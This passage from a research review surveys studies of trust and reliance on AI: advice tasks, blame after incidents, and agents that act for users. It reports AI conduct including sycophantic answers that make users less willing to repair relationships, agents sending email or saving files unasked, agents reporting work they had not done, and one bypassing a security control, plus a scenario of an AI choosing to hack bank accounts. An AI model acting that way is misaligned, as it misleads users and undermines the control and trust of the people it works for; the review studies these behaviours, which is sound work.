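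| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Flattery therefore raised trust modestly, so a company choosing between the two versions by trust score would choose the flattering one. But flattery changed people's judgement of the dispute much more. In the imagined disputes, people's belief that they were right rose by about two points on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by about one and a half.

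Cheng and colleagues measured trust with Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which scores performance and morals separately. Both scores rose by similar amounts, so separating them didn't help tell good reliance from bad in this study. Participants also called the flattering and critical versions objective or fair about equally often.

How bad this is depends on whether the flattering advice was wrong. In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in the worse advice, judged by the forum's verdict. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was in the right, and the critical version was as one-sided as the flattering one, so a participant who had behaved well would have had good reason to trust the flattering version more. The second experiment therefore shows that trust rises with agreement, whether or not the agreement is deserved.

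Both experiments also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, but not whether they did it. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people and again found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair their relationships.

### What predicted appropriate reliance?

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists to look for a trait other than trust that might identify good users. The doctors rated 24 pictures of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw a rating from a simulated AI and could revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong about five of the lesions.

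The doctors mostly ignored the AI's advice. Their RAIR was 10% and their RSR was 86%, and the advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Doctors who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR. The paper states that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures look like correlations (0.24 and −0.21) mistaken for percentages of variance. As in Paderborn, trust was linked about equally to accepting correct advice and accepting wrong advice.

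The other psychological measures didn't identify good users either:

- Doctors with a greater general propensity to trust technology trusted this AI more, and through that trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR.
- Doctors with more experience trusted the AI less, and had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR. The AI's advice did not improve accuracy significantly more or less for doctors with over five years of experience than for the others.
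- Enjoyment of technology, a sense of control over it, and need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) predicted neither trust nor reliance.

Confidence in the first answer looks more promising. Confident doctors had a higher RSR without a significantly lower RAIR, so they seem to have resisted more of the wrong advice without ignoring more of the correct advice. But Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from how close the first rating was to either end of the scale, and they counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong. A doctor who correctly rates a cancer at 65 is counted as wrong after moving ten points towards a mistaken AI, while a doctor who starts at 90 can move just as far and still be counted as right. Some of the apparent benefit of confidence may therefore come from the scoring.

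A study of students using a programming assistant gave clearer results. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot. Six of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. They measured appropriate reliance as the share of suggestions that a student correctly followed or rejected.

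| Measure | Correlation with appropriate reliance |
|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.37 |
| Self-rated programming knowledge | 0.37 |
| Confidence in own programming | 0.33 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot, after the task | −0.29 |
| Trust in the chatbot, after the task | −0.30 |

Students who trusted the chatbot more tended to follow more of its wrong suggestions (a correlation of 0.44), but trust had no significant correlation with rejecting correct ones. Unlike the results for dermatologists, this pattern does not seem to reflect a mere readiness to accept advice, which should also have made trusting students reject fewer correct suggestions.

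However, this doesn't show that lowering trust would make students better users. The students rated their trust after the task, so those who had spotted the chatbot's errors had a reason to trust it less. Skill at spotting errors could explain both their good decisions and their low trust. The chatbot was also wrong 43% of the time, and as the three-user example shows, trust can look harmful when a system is often wrong even if it would look helpful with a more accurate one.

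The estimates are imprecise too. With 50 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.30 runs from about −0.54 to −0.03. Pitts and colleagues also tested about 30 correlations, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. The link between trust and over-reliance is strong enough that it is probably not due to chance, but the weaker link between trust and appropriate reliance could be.

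Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard, predicted good use among the students but not among the dermatologists. One plausible reason is that the students could work through the suggested code and find a missing parenthesis or a faulty loop, while the dermatologists saw only a number on a scale and had very little to reason about.

Asking people how competent they are with AI can't simply replace asking about trust. In the student experiment, students' ratings of their own AI literacy did not correlate significantly with any kind of reliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on an AI literacy test. The average correlation was only 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), but all three studies came from one research programme. People may know more about their specific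 habits. Pitts's students answered questions such as whether they accepted suggestions without understanding them, and their answers correlated at 0.36 with their actual over-reliance.

### What changes in average trust can show

Trust ratings can still help show whether users notice a change in quality, because group averages often differ clearly between good and bad systems. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, average trust was 3.14 with a more reliable system and 2.30 with a less reliable one, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Trust also rose faster than reliance in Patton and Wickens's review, so it may be the more sensitive sign that users have noticed a change.

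If a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and finds a gap like this, it can conclude that users perceive a difference, but not that the version with higher trust gives better advice, because flattery can also produce a gap. Nor does the lack of a gap show that the versions are equally useful. In the same experiment, a more transparent version of the system helped people reach correct decisions about a quarter faster and with less reported workload, but trust stayed the same.

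Trust follows reliability less well when one system changes over time, as most AI products do. A research group at Dalhousie University in Canada tested this in three papers. Participants judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an automated aid whose reliability changed over 300 images. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues) measured trust and self-confidence. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) added a two-step task to measure switching as well. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), participants learned the right answer after every image.

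| Experiment | Change in reliability | Change in reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 100% to 50% | Fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 50% to 100% | Fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 70% to 100% | Rose |
| Holland and colleagues | 100% to 50% | No clear change |
| Holland and colleagues | 50% to 100% | No clear change |
| Holland and Neyedli | 100% to 50% | No clear change |
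| Holland and Neyedli | 50% to 100% | No clear change |

Trust moved in the right direction in only two of the seven groups. In one group it fell while the aid improved from useless to perfect, perhaps because people's first impression persisted. First impressions also seem to have mattered when people learned the right answers. Those who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no more accurate than a coin toss. A company therefore can't treat steady trust as evidence of steady quality, or falling trust as evidence of decline.

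In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, people switched to the aid's answer slightly more often as the aid improved and slightly less often as it deteriorated, although their trust did not follow its reliability. Switching could change in this way even if nobody noticed that the aid was changing. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which is probably when they feel least sure and are most willing to switch. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many correct answers, which people are more likely to keep.

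Even when average trust follows quality, people may not be making better decisions. Suppose an update makes user B's AI less reliable, so that it is right in only 70 of their 100 disagreements. B notices, trusts it less and starts to accept advice at the same rates as A. The fall in trust is accurate, and B now rejects 12 more pieces of wrong advice. But B also rejects 21 more pieces of correct advice, and so makes 63 correct decisions instead of the 72 B would have made at the old acceptance rates.

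## After an incident, does trust follow blame or judged competence?

When people learn that an AI system has caused harm, they may trust it less because they think it performs worse than they had thought, or because they blame it or its developer. Suppose Ruth's chatbot told her to rest her leg, she turned out to have a clot, and her trust score fell from 5 to 3. Either judgement could explain the drop. Her view of the chatbot's performance is directly relevant to whether she should follow its next answer, but blame may not be. If trust scores mainly follow blame, they are a poor guide to how well people use a system after an incident.

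To show that trust follows blame more than perceived competence, researchers would have to measure all three in the same people after an incident and find that blame predicts trust better. A correlation between blame and trust isn't enough, because a bad mistake can raise blame and lower both perceived competence and trust. Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, collected all three ratings from 301 people, but didn't compare how well blame and perceived capability predict each person's trust after the failure. The other experiments below each support a smaller part of the claim.

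Blame can also change independently of perceived competence. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read that an AI system had made money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had told it to hack, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose hacking itself, they rated the AI at 74 and the user at 50. The AI carried out the hack in both versions, so it showed much the same technical skill, but it received more blame when hacking was its own choice.

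### Identical road accidents

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, compared how people judged automated and human drivers in the same road incidents. They showed 206 people in the UK illustrated stories about six incidents, each with three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries. Half the participants read that the driver was an experienced person with an impeccable safety record, and the other half that it was an advanced automated system with an equally impeccable record. After each story, participants rated how much they blamed the driver or system and how much they would trust it to operate safely in future.

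In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the automated system more than the human driver and trusted it less. Within each group, people who assigned more blame tended to report less trust, which is the main evidence that blame and trust are linked. But before participants read any stories, Zhang and colleagues also asked them how much they trusted automated vehicles or human drivers. The table compares how closely the two earlier judgements correlated with trust after the incident.

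| Correlation with trust after the incident | Automated system | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the incident | −0.31 to −0.49 | −0.46 to −0.49 |
| Trust before the experiment | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.12 to 0.29 |

For human drivers, blame predicted trust after an incident better than prior trust did, but for automated systems prior trust was the better predictor. Prior trust in automated vehicles was almost unrelated to blame, so each must have contributed largely independently to later trust. Together they would explain roughly 45% to 60% of the variation in trust in the automated system. A low trust score after an incident may therefore reflect what someone thought of the technology beforehand more than the incident itself, and a company that surveys its users only after an accident can't separate the two.

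The sixth incident, in which pedestrians crossed the road near a stopped bus, went against the pattern. Participants blamed the human driver more than the automated system, but they didn't trust the human less. The gap in trust between the two only narrowed.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expected a human driver to foresee that bus passengers might cross the road. They tested this with 200 other people by varying how much warning the driver had. In the clear-warning version of one story, a pedestrian stood facing the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the version with little warning, the pedestrian faced away from the road and stepped backwards into it. Participants blamed the automated system more when there was little warning and the human more when the warning was clear. Trust again didn't reverse, since clear warning reduced participants' preference for the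 human driver but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers explain this by saying that people expect machines to react faster and humans to be better at reading a situation, and blame whichever one falls short of its supposed strengths. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how capable participants thought either driver was. If the explanation is right, perceived competence is partly a cause of blame, so a favourable opinion of a driver can increase it. Someone who thinks an automated car has superhuman reflexes has more reason to blame it for hitting a pedestrian than someone who thinks it can barely see.

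### Air traffic control and driving

Mei and colleagues asked people in the UK about both air traffic control and driving. Each participant read about an AI in one of three roles: a tool that made calculations for a human, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager in full control. Participants then rated the human and the AI from 1 to 10, including how much they would still trust each after a failure had been fixed. The 301 people who rated capability were a convenience sample. A further 988, chosen to represent the population, rated only trust and blame.

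The paper reports in its results section that humans lost more trust than AI, but in its discussion that AI lost more. In the regression estimates, which of them lost more depends on the sample and the task. The table shows the falls in trust for the arrangement in which the AI was a tool. These figures come from a model that assumes the gap between human and AI is the same in all three arrangements.

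| Sample and task | Extra blame on the AI | Fall in trust in the human | Fall in trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative, air traffic control | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Representative, driving | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Convenience, air traffic control | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Convenience, driving | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Participants blamed the AI more on average, yet in three of the four comparisons they lost more trust in the human. If blame alone determined loss of trust, they would have lost more trust in the AI in all four. One possible reason they didn't is that trust in the AI started about two to three points lower, so it had less room to fall.

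Comparing the three arrangements gives more support to the blame account. Participants blamed the human more than the AI only when the AI was a trainee and the human supervisor had failed to step in. Trust in humans also suffered most in that arrangement. But a supervisor who misses a trainee's mistake has also performed badly, so perceived competence could explain this result too.

The capability ratings don't show whether trust follows blame or judged competence. People rated the AI as less capable than the human by 1.7 points in air traffic control and 1.3 in driving. They also rated it as less honest, by 1.7 and 1.2 points, although nothing in the failures involved dishonesty. People seem to have preferred the human in several ways at once. To answer the question, a study would need to check whether the individuals who assigned the most blame or those who gave the lowest capability ratings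 had the least trust left after the failure.

*When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) reports another pair of experiments, in which university students reviewed scenarios about automation failures and rated both responsibility and trustworthiness. The ratings diverged, which suggests that the students based them on different cues. This counts against the idea that trust is simply the opposite of blame, though responsibility is broader than blame, since a person can be responsible for something without having done wrong.

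The shares of responsibility that the students assigned to the operators, the developers and the AI also added up to more than 100%. Schoenherr and Thomson consider this not wholly rational, but it can make sense. For example, if two nurses must each check a dose and neither does, both can be fully responsible. Schoenherr and Thomson also suggest that trust in an AI may stand in for trust in its developers.

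### When an AI corrects a human expert

Two experiments from Colorado State University examined the reverse situation, in which a human makes the mistake and an AI catches it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with an academic advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course, and then either the advisor found the problem in a rule book or an AI assistant pointed it out. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

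The advisor's error lowered trust in the advisor and made participants less willing to use the same advisor again. Trust in the AI assistant didn't change significantly. It also made no significant difference whether the advisor asked the AI for help or the AI monitored the conversation automatically.

In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to watch a video of an ultrasound scan for deep vein thrombosis, the kind of clot that Ruth might have, and imagine they were the patient. In the versions with errors, the technician lost sight of the vein or produced a poor image, then corrected the problem with help from a reference book or an AI. In the pooled data from both experiments, the experts' errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the human-AI team.

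The advising paper leans toward the conclusion that trust followed responsibility, but it acknowledges inferring responsibility from the trust ratings instead of measuring it. The measures in the medical experiment don't include responsibility either. The results also can't show whether trust followed blame or judged competence, because the AI was always right when it intervened. Participants had no reason to blame it or doubt its competence, so trust in it should have held up under either explanation.

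*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), offers some support for the responsibility explanation. In four studies, about 1,800 participants imagined a two-member bank team whose work on loans had gone wrong. They assigned a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, apparently because they thought the AI had less autonomy. So people may well have held the advisor and the technician responsible, but this doesn't show that doing so lowered their trust in them.

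The Colorado experiments complicate the blame account. Overlooking a course rule or losing sight of a vein is a failure of skill, but participants also rated the experts who made errors lower on integrity and benevolence. This is the reverse of the spillover in McGrath and colleagues' stories about a phone assistant, where dishonesty seemed to lower judgments of competence. A questionnaire with moral items can therefore record an ordinary mistake as a moral failing, even if nobody would call it one when asked.

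### Mistakes and deliberate choices

A failure of ability and a moral failure can have the same consequences. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students played two military missions in a computer game. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. On each mission, a bomb went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. On one mission, the partner later said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

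Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

| Rating | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
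| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the explosion, before anyone knew the cause, ability ratings fell by about 1.7 points and the moral ratings (benevolence and integrity) by less than one point. This suggests people first take an unexplained failure as a sign of incompetence. The explanation mattered mostly for the moral ratings. After the partner admitted an error, benevolence and integrity nearly returned to their original levels. After it described a deliberate choice, integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. Ability recovered a little in both cases. The results were the same for robots and humans.

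Averaging the three ratings into one score would give about 3.5 after the error and 2.9 after the choice. The moral ratings account for about nine tenths of this gap. Someone who read the score as a measure of competence would conclude that the partner with the weak sensor was more competent.

The experiment doesn't show that blame caused the difference, because Kox and colleagues didn't measure blame. The explanations also differed in more than one way. "I failed to advise you correctly" comes close to an apology, while the partner that chose speed didn't admit doing anything wrong. Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion.

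Even so, it is odd that the ability ratings recovered after the error. The partner had just revealed that its sensor couldn't detect the explosive, which is a good reason not to follow it through a minefield. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor and not the partner. That is fair for a human soldier with a faulty detector, but strange for a robot, because the sensor is part of the robot.

### Evidence for competence

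In an experiment with a real robot, the drop in trust looked more like a judgement of competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted how many were left in storage. The robot succeeded at each task, then failed at it. After the failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event.

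| Task | After success | After failure | After the apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The rating for whether the robot met the needs of the task fell the most, from 86 to 41 for fetching and from 81 to 42 for counting. Among groups of related items, those about competence and consistency fell more than those about friendliness or decision-making. But this is weak evidence against the blame account, because the ratings did not cover blame. Students who gave a low rating may also have only been describing what happened, since a robot that has just failed to bring a brick has not met the needs of the task.

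The apology had the opposite pattern. After the fetching task, ratings of the robot's friendliness rose above their level before the students had worked with it, while competence recovered only partly. Overall trust rose by about eight points after each apology, although the robot had done nothing in the meantime to show that it would succeed next time. The study had no comparison group without an apology, so part of the rise may have happened anyway. Still, when people use trust ratings to judge whether a company has fixed a problem, a well-designed apology could raise the ratings without a fix.

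Naderi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with simulated construction tasks in which workers who blamed themselves for a failure kept more trust in the robot than those who blamed the robot. This result fits the blame account, but it fits the competence account equally well, because people who think they caused a failure have no reason to think less of the robot's abilities.

When nothing has gone wrong, competence appears to affect trust much more than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people talked to versions of a chatbot instructed to show low, medium or high competence and warmth. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6.

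This comparison may exaggerate the importance of competence, because the least competent chatbot may have been more incompetent than the least warm one was cold. Warmth also isn't the same as being free of blame, since a charming doctor can be negligent. The comparison makes it likely that competence dominates everyday trust ratings, but people may weigh competence and blame differently after an incident in which someone is to blame for harm.

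### Is it a mistake to let blame affect trust?

If blame does affect trust, the effect may be rational, because fault can be evidence about future errors. Suppose half of all health chatbots come from careful companies and miss 2% of blood clots, and the other half come from careless companies and miss 10%. Before the incident, Ruth should expect her chatbot to miss 6%. After it misses her clot, it is five times as likely to come from a careless company as from a careful one, so she should expect it to miss about 8.7% in future. If she then learns that the company skipped its safety tests, and only careless companies do that, her estimate should rise to 10%. If she learns instead that the company was careful, her estimate should fall to 2%, which is a larger change than the incident itself caused.

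Fault matters less once a system has a long record. If independent doctors have checked the chatbot on thousands of swollen legs and found that it misses 2% of clots, the company's carelessness doesn't change that figure. The carelessness may still be a reason for caution about the next update or about untested questions.

A moral failing can also show when a system will let someone down. The partner that preferred speed to safety in the game by Kox and colleagues may be dangerous only when time is short. Students who lowered their benevolence ratings had learnt something useful about the partner that an overall trust score wouldn't show.

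Blame is misleading when several parties made mistakes but only one is blamed. In Mei and colleagues' trainee arrangement, the AI made the original misjudgement and the human failed to stop it. Participants blamed the human more, which was reasonable because supervision was the human's job. But someone who based their trust in the AI on blame alone would overlook an error that the AI may well repeat when nobody is checking. If people generally assign more responsibility to humans who work with AI, as Nyilasy and colleagues found, having a human in the loop could protect an AI system's reputation without making the system more accurate.

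Trust can also fall because an error did more harm, even if a less harmful one would have revealed just as much about the system. In one story used by Zhang and colleagues, a vehicle swerves to avoid a child and, depending on the ending, hits nothing, hits a parked car, or hits the car and injures its passenger. Across the stories, participants blamed the automated system more than the human only after a collision, and the gap in trust between the two was smaller after a near miss. Much of the difference between the endings was luck, though a vehicle that hits a parked car may have steered slightly worse than one that misses it.

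Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, kept accuracy constant. Their 364 participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each watched an AI classify 14 images. In the versions with an error, the AI's only mistake was to flag one harmless image as dangerous. The researchers varied the error's severity and whether it came first, last or somewhere in between.

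Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when the last error was minor. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". The pairwise differences were significant only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.91 points more than a minor one.

Trust involves a willingness to risk harm, so people should demand more of a system when its mistakes are more serious. A system that is wrong once in 14 images may be acceptable if its mistakes are trivial, but not if they could get someone killed. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is different from assigning blame. It is also different from judging accuracy, and perceived accuracy should have been the same in both cases.

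Losing more trust in a system because its error came late is harder to justify. If the system hasn't changed, an error on the last image is no stronger evidence about it than an error on the first. Someone who suspects that the system is getting worse has a reason to take a late error more seriously, but one error is weak evidence of a decline. The evidence that timing affects trust is also weaker than the headline result suggests. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the effect of timing was only just significant. They also don't list the difference between a severe error at the end and one at the start among their significant comparisons.

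### What people do after an incident

These experiments reveal little about reliance, mostly because of their design. Participants in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues read about incidents and gave ratings. Researchers told the students on the military missions to stay as close to their partner as possible, so the students kept following it after the explosion whatever they thought of it. In the advising experiment, participants were told to follow the guidance and could not check it.

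After both missions, students in the military game rated whether they would take each partner on another one. The partner that had made an error averaged about 3.0 out of 5, and the one that had chosen speed averaged 2.5. This difference wasn't significant, although the benevolence ratings differed by more than a point. With only 44 students, the experiment could have missed a real difference in willingness. But people may also be almost as willing to work with a partner when they think much worse of its motives.

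That willingness correlated with how intelligent the students thought the partner was (0.73 after the error and 0.54 after the choice) and with how likeable they found it (0.68 and 0.48). These figures are too close to say which mattered more, and likeability is only loosely related to blame.

Naderi and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking students whether they would give the robot a similar task again, but they used the answers only as a secondary check on the trust ratings. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people came to follow a consistently wrong chatbot only 21% of the time. This shows that reliance can fall sharply after errors, but it can't show whether blame contributed.

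A loss of trust can make decisions better or worse, depending on which advice people stop following. In the 100 written cases of calf pain, Ruth was right 70 times on her own and 76 times with the chatbot's help. If the incident made her so angry with the company that she rejected all the chatbot's advice, she would go back to 70. Suppose instead she learnt that the chatbot does badly on patients with unusual medical histories. If she ignored it in those cases and followed it whenever they disagreed about ordinary symptoms, she would get 84 right. Her trust score might fall either way.

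## Do the laboratory findings hold for AI systems in daily use?

In most experiments so far, the researchers chose the questions, knew the right answers, and made sure participants saw the AI's advice. In daily life, people first decide whether to consult an AI system, and that decision can matter more than what they do with its answer.

Suppose Tom faces 100 health questions. On his own, he would get 57 right out of the 60 he feels sure about, but only 13 out of the 40 he feels unsure about. A chatbot gets 80% right in both groups. If Tom asks it only when he is unsure, and accepts every answer, he makes 57 + 32 = 89 correct decisions, compared with 70 on his own and 80 if he always followed the chatbot. A researcher who looked only at his 40 conversations would see that he accepted all eight wrong answers, but not that he chose well when to ask. An experiment that shows everyone the advice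 can't measure that choice either.

People also seldom find out whether an answer was right. Some mistakes become obvious, such as wrong opening hours for a museum, but someone who copies a chatbot's wrong figure into a report may never learn of the error. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, reliance on a bad chatbot fell only when people saw evidence of its errors. Without such evidence, people may keep relying on a bad system for much longer than they would in a laboratory that gives feedback.

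### Why students ask the source they trust less

Access and embarrassment can also affect whom people ask for help. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, researchers interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI, some of which contained mistakes, and talked about where they go for help with their studies.

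The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because these people had taught the material before and knew where students get stuck. But the students often avoided asking them because they were afraid of looking incompetent or didn't want to be a bother. They doubted the AI's reasoning and maths, yet used it a lot because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

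Eight interviews can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. The students also described their own habits, and nobody counted how often they asked each source. Trust may still influence which source they ask. A student who always trusts teaching assistants more than AI may still ask the AI more often about subjects where they trust it more than in others.

It can also be sensible to use a source often without fully trusting it. Asking a chatbot takes almost no effort, and students can check its answers in private. Their behaviour would be a problem if they accepted answers without checking them when they could have, or if embarrassment kept them from getting help that only a person could give. A questionnaire about trust in AI would miss the second problem, because that problem comes from how students feel about asking people.

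### When the system acts for the user

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can decide what to do with it. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as sending emails or changing files, may act before its user has a chance to decide. The user has to judge both whether the work is good and whether the agent should have acted.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The tasks used invented files and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

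| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking.

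However, the students had told the agent to write and send the email, so it is debatable whether it exceeded its authority. One student acknowledged asking for this but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text. People apparently expect a separate chance to approve some actions even after requesting them. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file nobody had asked for.

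Pochampally and colleagues say trust dropped because an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. The assignment check had higher stakes but caused less concern, probably because the students could look at the result before submitting it. But the email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect doubts about the agent's competence. Even the wish for approval is partly about quality, since one reason to preview an email is to fix it. The study therefore shows that people consider both the consequences of an action and the agent's competence, but not how much each contributes to trust.

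Agents create a new kind of case for measuring reliance. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to find a clinic for her leg, and it picks the best one and books an appointment with a non-refundable fee. By the usual formulas, she followed correct advice, but if she wanted only a recommendation, she gave the agent too much freedom.

### What users say they would do after an agent fails

A larger study suggests that users treat overstepping differently from other failures. Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They sorted these into 23 kinds of failure. Some involved authority, such as making changes nobody had requested. Others involved honesty or effort, such as reporting work the agent hadn't done or running for hours without progress.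 The researchers left out cases where the agent wasn't able to do the task.

The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios. Each person rated five kinds of failure. One rating was how likely they would be to delegate to an agent afterwards, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The average was 2.14 when the agent had bypassed a security control, and about 3.0, the middle of the scale, for the other failures. No other single kind of failure differed clearly from the rest, but with only 14 to 17 ratings for each, the study could have missed moderate differences.

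These ratings measure stated intentions. Nobody recorded whether participants delegated less after a real failure, and the ratings don't show which tasks they would still hand over.

Their written answers suggest that the way people delegate may change more than whether they do. One participant described an agent that had gone beyond its task. The participant threw away its changes, redid the work, and now checks every change instead of relying on the agent's summary, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. A count of this person's delegated tasks would show almost no change, although they now supervise the agent much more closely.

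People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and their willingness to delegate afterwards was nearly a point higher on the five-point scale. Mittal and colleagues compare this to the finding that people making risky choices give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Experienced users may also know how to repair the damage. But the researchers recruited frequent users of agents, so the sample probably excluded anyone who had given up on agents permanently after a bad failure.

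A user's trust in an agent may rest on the failures that are visible and memorable, which is a reason for caution when asking people to rate their trust from memory. At the start of the study, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure that fitted the definition. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

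### Signs of over-reliance in clicks and scrolling

If people can't recall or notice these failures, their behaviour while they work may still reveal over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 77 participants. A browser extension recorded their typing, clicking, scrolling, copying and pasting during three kinds of task, each with a 15-minute limit. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible but wrong information and to defend it when challenged.

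| Task | Planted errors | Label for over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | How much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a science article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 wrong details | Share of the errors left in the plan |

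Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into pieces of 10 to 60 seconds and used a computer to group similar pieces, which produced 154 groups. In 54 of them, the labels were consistent enough to predict the labels of new pieces in the same group. Of these 54 groups, 18 were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance.

When planning the trip, people who over-relied on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while the others did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text. In the ranking task, some over-reliant participants went back to the chatbot for every item, while those who relied on it less tended to read its answer once and then do the ranking themselves. People who left fewer errors in the summary and the travel plan were more likely to have read the task first.

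Such signs are hard to interpret. One group of nine people scored high on over-reliance even though they seemed to use the chatbot carefully. They paused, then wrote and rewrote questions to it, in some cases because they doubted its ranking. One reported that the chatbot "convinced me" after a discussion of their disagreements.

Liu and colleagues had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance, so their study doesn't give an accuracy rate for detecting over-reliant users. They also gave each short piece of behaviour the label of the whole task, so if someone checked nine facts carefully and copied the tenth without looking, all the pieces got the same label.

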